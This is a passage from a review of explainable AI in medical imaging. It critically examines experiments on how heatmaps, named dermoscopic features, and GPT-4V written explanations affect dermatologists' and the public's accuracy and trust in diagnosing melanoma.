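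These figures are better evidence of the direction of the effects than of clinical performance. Participants' accuracy before the AI's help was close to chance. Of the 94 participants, 40 took part on a mobile phone and only three used a diagnostic display.

### Would validation be better than explanation?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that clinicians don't need explanations of individual predictions. They say current explanation methods are unlikely to create justified trust, make decisions transparent or reduce bias when a doctor has to decide about one patient. They recommend thorough testing instead, including on patients from hospitals that didn't supply the training data.

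*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), which Ghassemi co-wrote, extends the argument. It compares AI to paracetamol, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades without fully understanding how it works, because clinical testing showed that it was effective. The paper proposes that experts check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. Users would rely on the certified system as they rely on an approved drug. Developers would still study the network's internals, but nobody would present simplified versions of that research to doctors as reasons to trust a prediction.

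This position is common among ethicists. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a 2024 review, covered 44 publications, of which 27 held that explainability is not a general ethical requirement for AI decision support systems and 17 held that it is. A frequent argument against the requirement is that it sets a double standard, since doctors can't always explain their own decisions.

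The evidence from chest X-rays partly supports Afroogh and colleagues. Explanations failed to protect clinicians from biased models, and testing those models separately on patients over 80 would have exposed the age shortcut without any heatmaps. But Afroogh and colleagues overstate this evidence. They cite the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with biased AI and explanations as one reason to think that explanations can be counterproductive, and leave out the 11.3-point fall without explanations. The biased predictions lowered accuracy, and the heatmaps, if anything, slightly reduced the loss.

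They also argue, following Rudin, that an approximate explanation can't be fully faithful to the model. That matters less for a box that marks a suspected rib fracture, because the doctor can look at the rib. The box is useful if there is a fracture inside it, even if it doesn't show how the network found the fracture.

One reply is that explanations help settle disagreements. If the AI reports pneumonia and the doctor sees clear lungs, an explanation could help her decide which of them is wrong. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2020) argues that explanations do help with this, mostly for systematic errors and biases and much less for random mistakes. Jabbour and colleagues tested almost exactly this situation, and heatmaps did not clearly help. Better explanations or better-trained doctors may still change that result, but supporters of this view now need to provide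 the evidence.

Some defend explanations against the charge of oversimplifying by comparing them to the ideal gas law, which leaves out most of what real gas molecules do but still helps people understand gases. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) includes this comparison in setting out the arguments on both sides. The comparison works only if the simplification keeps what matters. Physicists know when the gas law fails, but a doctor usually can't tell when a heatmap does.

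A third reply, from *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), is that accuracy isn't enough when AI helps allocate scarce medical resources, because a fair procedure requires reasons. This is persuasive when a patient has lost a place on a waiting list, but it matters less when a radiologist is deciding whether a lung has collapsed, because that patient mainly needs the answer to be right.

The drug analogy also has limits. A paracetamol tablet is the same in every hospital, but a classifier can perform differently with another X-ray machine or another mix of patients, so a certificate from one hospital may not apply at another. Validation also gives only an average over many patients. If a system is right 95% of the time, the doctor still has to decide whether it is wrong about this patient, and she can't use the accuracy figure to work out which part of the X-ray to check.

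The Thai radiologists asked for heatmaps, but also for the system's sensitivity and specificity (the shares of diseased and healthy cases it classifies correctly) and a list of what it does badly. Testing the software alone wouldn't show how best to present this information. In the ChestAId experiment, both groups received equally accurate advice, but physicians who saw boxes made better use of correct advice than those who saw example X-rays.

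## Dermatologists and the public judging skin lesions

A box around a suspected fracture shows a radiologist where to look, but a dark spot on the skin is usually easy to find. The hard part is deciding whether it is a melanoma, which causes most skin cancer deaths, or a nevus, a harmless mole. Dermatologists decide using a magnifying dermatoscope, and other people increasingly use a phone. This is one of the few tasks on which researchers have tested explanations with both experts and the public.

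### A classifier that uses dermatologists' terms

A heatmap can show which part of a mole influenced the network's classification, but not which feature the network used there. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) call this the interpretability gap and try to close it with a classifier that outputs the name and location of each feature it detects.

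The names come from a list of established diagnostic signs, which include grey patterns, white lines, and black dots near the edge of the lesion for melanoma, and only one pattern and one colour for a harmless mole. Fourteen dermatologists applied the list to 3,611 dermoscopic images of biopsied lesions. They were told the correct diagnosis, chose the features that justified it, and marked where each one was.

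The network learned to predict these features instead of the diagnosis. A simple rule then calls the lesion a melanoma if the network has found at least two signs of melanoma. To make the network look for each feature in the right place, training also compares its Grad-CAM map with the region that the dermatologists marked:

loss = classification error + 10 × (1 − overlap)

overlap = 2 Σ *a*ᵢ*h*ᵢ / (Σ *a*ᵢ + Σ *h*ᵢ)

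Here *a*ᵢ is the map's value at position *i*, and *h*ᵢ is 1 inside the marked region and 0 outside it. Suppose an image has only four cells and the dermatologists marked grey patterns in the first. A map with values of 0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0 has an overlap of 2 × 0.8 / (1 + 1) = 0.8, which adds 2 to the loss. A map that highlights only the fourth cell, which contains a ruler, has an overlap of 0 and adds 10.

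The classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 81%. An ordinary network trained without the dermatologists' annotations scored 80%, so using the named features did not reduce accuracy.

The diagnosis follows from the named features by design, as in a concept bottleneck model, but the locations are less certain to be faithful. They come from Grad-CAM maps that training has pushed towards the places dermatologists would mark, so they would look plausible either way. Chanda and colleagues report that the maps' average value was 35.9 times as high inside the lesion as outside it, compared with 4.1 times for the ordinary network, and take this as a sign that their classifier depends less on irrelevant surroundings. But training rewarded the maps for staying near the marked regions, so the ratio probably exaggerates the improvement. Changing the surrounding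 skin and rerunning the classifier, as auditors of other skin classifiers have done, would give stronger evidence.

The dermatologist sees the name of each feature with an outline around its most important region. The text reads "strong evidence" if the network's score for the feature is above 0.7 and "some evidence" otherwise. The scores are first adjusted to match how often the network is right. The team chose outlines because the two dermatologists it consulted found that coloured heatmaps hid the lesion, so they would have had to keep switching between the heatmap and the original image.

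Some dermatologists have judged heatmaps more favourably. In *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques* (Giavina-Bianchi, Vitor and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists compared heatmaps of 100 melanomas with three clinical signs: asymmetry, an irregular border and uneven colour. Grad-CAM's maps agreed at least partly with the signs in 93.6% of comparisons, the highest rate of the five methods, and Score-CAM's in 84.6%, the lowest. This is weak evidence for heatmaps, because the two dermatologists were among the paper's authors and every image was a melanoma that the classifier had already recognised. They also scored asymmetry by checking whether the heatmap itself was lopsided, which can happen for many reasons unrelated to the lesion's shape.

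### What the explanations added to the AI's diagnosis

Chanda and colleagues tested their system on 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training. Each judged the same 15 images, about half of them melanomas, in three rounds at least two weeks apart. They were not told that the images would repeat. In the first round they worked without the AI, and they also chose features from the list and marked them on the image. In the second they saw the AI's diagnosis, and in the third the diagnosis with its explanation.

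| | No AI | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Average confidence (1 to 10) | | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the AI's diagnosis (1 to 10) | | 6.7 | 7.0 |

(The last two rows are calculated from averages that the paper gives for subsets of the images.)

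Seeing the AI's diagnosis raised the dermatologists' accuracy by about six percentage points. Adding the explanation raised it by another 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). Even with both, the dermatologists were less accurate than the classifier, which was right about 81% of the time.

Explanations made people agree with the AI slightly more often. The increase was larger when the AI was wrong, at 4.8 points, but that figure comes from relatively few images and wasn't statistically significant. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the explanations caused overreliance, but it also gives no sign that they helped dermatologists notice the AI's errors.

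The paper reports larger effects on trust and confidence, the two measures named in its title. Compared with the AI's diagnosis alone, explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. But the average ratings rose by only about 0.3 points out of 10, or 3% to 4%. The discrepancy probably arose because the team calculated a percentage change for each image and then averaged the percentages. For example, if one rating rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, the changes of +100% and −50% average to +25%, even though the average rating is still 6. The increases in trust and confidence were probably real, but much smaller than the reported percentages.

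Trust depended far more on whether the dermatologist agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when she did and 4.8 when she didn't. For lesions that both she and the AI called melanoma, trust was also somewhat higher when the AI named the same features she had named in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). The radiographers' trust in their AI followed the same pattern.

Matching a dermatologist's reasons is difficult because dermatologists often disagree about them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the features that two participants chose for the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28. The AI's overlap with the participants was 0.27, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

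Named features can also reflect the habits of the people who supplied them. One annotator labelled most of the harmless moles "melanoma simulator", meaning a mole that resembles a melanoma. This became the network's most common reason for classifying a lesion as a mole, and many participants disagreed with it. For moles, participants tended to trust the AI slightly less when their features overlapped more with the AI's.

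The explanations seemed to help most when the reader already used this vocabulary. Dermatologists who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy gained more from the explanations than others. Dermatologists who rarely used a dermatoscope were the most accurate group when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. The correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2, but it makes sense that "pseudopods at the lesion margin" would be more useful to someone who regularly looks for them.

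### Tracking dermatologists' eyes

A later experiment found a clearer benefit. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each judged 16 images, half of them melanomas. They saw only the AI's diagnosis in the first round, and the diagnosis with an explanation in the second, at least two weeks later. Most took part at home while a webcam tracked their eyes. Another 25 wore a dedicated eye tracker, which is more precise.

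| | Dermatologists | AI diagnosis | AI diagnosis and explanation | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | 51 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 0.018 |
| Dedicated eye tracker | 25 | 84.0% | 86.3% | 0.31 |
| Everyone | 76 | 79.9% | 82.7% | 0.013 |

Balanced accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points overall, or a little less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy rose for 34 people, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

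The team suggests several reasons why this gain was significant when the earlier one wasn't. Participants only had to diagnose the lesions, without rating their trust and confidence. The classifier was more accurate, and the display showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the earlier display also included features the network was unsure about. All of these could matter, but a rough calculation from the published *p*-values shows that the two gains, 0.9 and 2.8 points, are close enough to differ by chance.

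Both experiments also showed the explanations last, on images the participants had already judged. Chanda and colleagues cite research on radiologists to argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images. That makes it less likely that people recalled their earlier answers, but they might still have become better at the task or taken more care the second time. Giving half the participants the explanations first would have controlled for this.

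The more accurate classifier also has a less faithful explanation. In the 2024 system, the diagnosis depended on how many signs of melanoma the network found. The 2025 system has separate outputs for the diagnosis and the features, which let the team train it on images that no dermatologist had annotated. Because the outputs are separate, the network could classify a lesion as melanoma for reasons that don't appear among the named features. If the explanations did improve accuracy, they may have done so by pointing out useful signs in the lesion, even if they didn't show how the network reached its answer.

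The eye trackers counted fixations, the moments when a person's gaze rests on one point. These are the average counts per image:

| | Dermatologist agreed with the AI | Dermatologist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnosis | 14.2 | 19.6 |
| AI diagnosis and explanation | 16.7 | 22.7 |

Dermatologists looked around more when they disagreed with the AI, whether or not they saw explanations. This suggests that they took a second look before dismissing the AI's answer. But some of the extra looking may have been due to ambiguous lesions, which would make people look longer and be more likely to disagree.

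Explanations added two or three fixations per image, probably because there was more to look at. Disagreement still took about as much extra looking as before. When the AI was wrong, the number of fixations did not differ significantly between the two rounds. Eye tracking can't show whether a dermatologist who looks at an outline is checking the feature, struggling to understand it or just noticing a white line. Chanda and colleagues suggest asking participants to think aloud in future experiments.

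More experienced dermatologists needed fewer fixations, but they benefited from the explanations no more or less than others did. This differs from the 2024 result, perhaps because the later experiment measured experience in years of practice and the earlier one measured it by how much people reported using dermoscopy.

### Explanations written by language models

Naming features in this way requires a lot of expert annotation, but a language model can write an explanation without it. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first measures the lesion. For asymmetry, it compares the lesion with its mirror image and divides the total difference by the lesion's area. For the border, it calculates the average curvature, and for colour, it calculates how much the hue, saturation and brightness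 vary. CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text, adds descriptions such as "blue-gray areas". A language model then turns the measurements and descriptions into a report.

A reader can check the measurements, but the language model writes the report from them and CLIP's descriptions, without access to the calculation behind the diagnosis. Training pushes the classifier's internal representation of an image towards the measurements. This should make the report more relevant to the classifier, but doesn't ensure that it gives the real reasons for the diagnosis. Three dermatologists gave the system an average of 4.6 out of 5 for interpretability and 4.0 for clinical usefulness. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the reports improved anyone's diagnoses.

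Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested written explanations on a large scale. They recruited 623 members of the public, who each judged whether 12 ordinary photographs showed a melanoma or a mole. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Everyone in the experiment saw its diagnosis and its confidence, and different groups also saw one of the following:

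- a Grad-CAM heatmap
- similar images with the same label as the AI's diagnosis
- a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images

Overall, the AI's help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows how much each format changed people's accuracy, in percentage points:

| | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
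| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The four formats rank in the same order in every column, so the explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. This is what would happen if explanations mainly made people follow the AI more often. The heatmap barely differed from the diagnosis alone. Text had the largest effect in both directions, and it hurt significantly more than the diagnosis alone when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.035).

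Written explanations still gave the best overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. Based on these figures, people are more accurate with a written explanation than with the diagnosis alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. But that calculation treats a missed melanoma and an unnecessary trip to the doctor as equally bad. Most of the AI's benefit came from harmless moles, on which accuracy rose by 11 points. Half of the images were melanomas, so the overall gain of six points implies that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

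The text was persuasive partly because the signs of melanoma are matters of degree. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V started from that diagnosis and wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was roughly true, as it is of many moles. A dermatologist knows how much asymmetry is suspicious, but someone who doesn't can see that the mole is lopsided and conclude that the AI is right. Checking the explanation against the image is supposed to protect people from errors, but it can make them more confident in the wrong answer.

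People also had trouble recognising a poor explanation. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and informativeness. When the AI was right, text persuaded people more than heatmaps or similar images did. This advantage was clearest among the low-quality explanations.

More encouragingly, the gap in people's accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from 3.3 to 1.7 percentage points with the classifier's help. Xu and colleagues had trained the classifier to perform about equally well on both, a sensible precaution because audits have found unequal performance in other skin classifiers.

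### Are family doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who often see a skin problem before a dermatologist does. The AI's diagnosis alone helped them most. The paper calls them resilient because they benefited from AI help whether or not the AI was right. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article from MIT IMES, one of the institutions involved, lead author Orson Xu says that the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner.

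This may well be true, but the comparison doesn't show it, because the physicians had a different and much harder task. They saw different images, had help from a different classifier, and had to type in their top three diagnoses instead of choosing between two options. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice can't reduce accuracy that low by much, whereas the public's accuracy started at about 70% and could fall much further.

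Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks aren't comparable, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. Comparing the students with the physicians is fairer, although it doesn't directly test the public. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, the effect of persuasive explanations decreases sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

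A fairer test of expertise would show dermatologists, family doctors and the public the same melanomas and moles with the same written explanations. None of the three experiments did that. The dermatologists saw short feature names with outlines, and the public saw fluent paragraphs, so a difference in their responses could come from the format as much as from the training.

The order mattered for both groups. Half the participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the other half saw the AI's first. When the AI was wrong, people who had seen its answer first did worse. This supports the idea that doctors reading X-rays should write down a diagnosis before they look at the advice. A phone app could ask its users to do the same, though many would probably guess or skip the question.

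### Warning the public about the AI's limitations

If people can't tell from an explanation when the AI is wrong, it might help to tell them in advance how it can fail. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* tested this on 418 UK adults, a sample chosen to match the population in age, sex and region. They didn't diagnose anything. For each of 15 lesions, they saw a panel with three kinds of information:

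- a melanoma score from 0 to 100
- a reliability score from 0 to 100, which was lower if the image was unlike those in the training set
- a heatmap made with Integrated Gradients, with an outline of the lesion drawn by an expert

Participants then rated how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was and how accurate it was. The 10% with the best accuracy estimates earned a £1.50 bonus.

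Before starting, each participant saw one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The fifth showed one of each and then demonstrated a limitation: rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the AI's prediction a lot.

The researchers measured calibration as the distance between a person's average rating and the AI's actual performance. They used six benchmarks for that performance, including the share of correct predictions among the cases the person had seen. Only the warning about limitations made a reasonably consistent difference. People who saw it differed in calibration from people who saw no examples on three of the six benchmarks for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. The introductions made no difference to answers on a general questionnaire about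 trust in the system once the researchers had accounted for people's existing attitudes.

Surprisingly, people who saw the warning also rated the predictions about six points higher out of 100, for both trust and accuracy, than people who saw no examples. Perhaps the system seemed more honest because it was open about its weaknesses, or more carefully built because its introduction was longer.

This makes the effect on calibration less impressive. Raising everyone's ratings by six points brings them closer to a high benchmark and further from a low one, even if people are no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. If the warning made users more discerning, it should have widened the gap between their ratings of correct and incorrect predictions, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

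The paper also concludes that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction. Each person received one of five sets of 15 cases, and the set explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust was calibrated, compared with about 3% for the introduction. But much of this could come from the way calibration was calculated. Someone who answers 70% every time is perfectly calibrated if the AI is right about 70% of the cases in their set, but off by 20 points if it is right about 90%. The set would then explain a lot of the variation in calibration even among people who ignored the cases. It explained only 6.4% of the variation in the raw trust ratings.

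Calibration showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases. The evidence is indirect, because the statistical models meant to track calibration from case to case didn't produce reliable estimates. The researchers could only examine the ratings themselves, which barely changed. People were unlikely to learn much, since they never found out which predictions were right. Users of a real app have a similar problem, because they may not find out for months or years whether a low melanoma score for a mole was right.

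All five groups saw the same panel, so the experiment can't show whether the heatmap improved calibration, worsened it or had no effect. It also can't separate the heatmap's effect from that of the reliability score, which is a more direct warning that a prediction may be wrong. Some cases deliberately made the two conflict. In one, the melanoma score was 98 and the heatmap closely matched the expert's outline, but the reliability score was only 11. The published data could help show whether people took the low score seriously or were reassured by the convincing heatmap.
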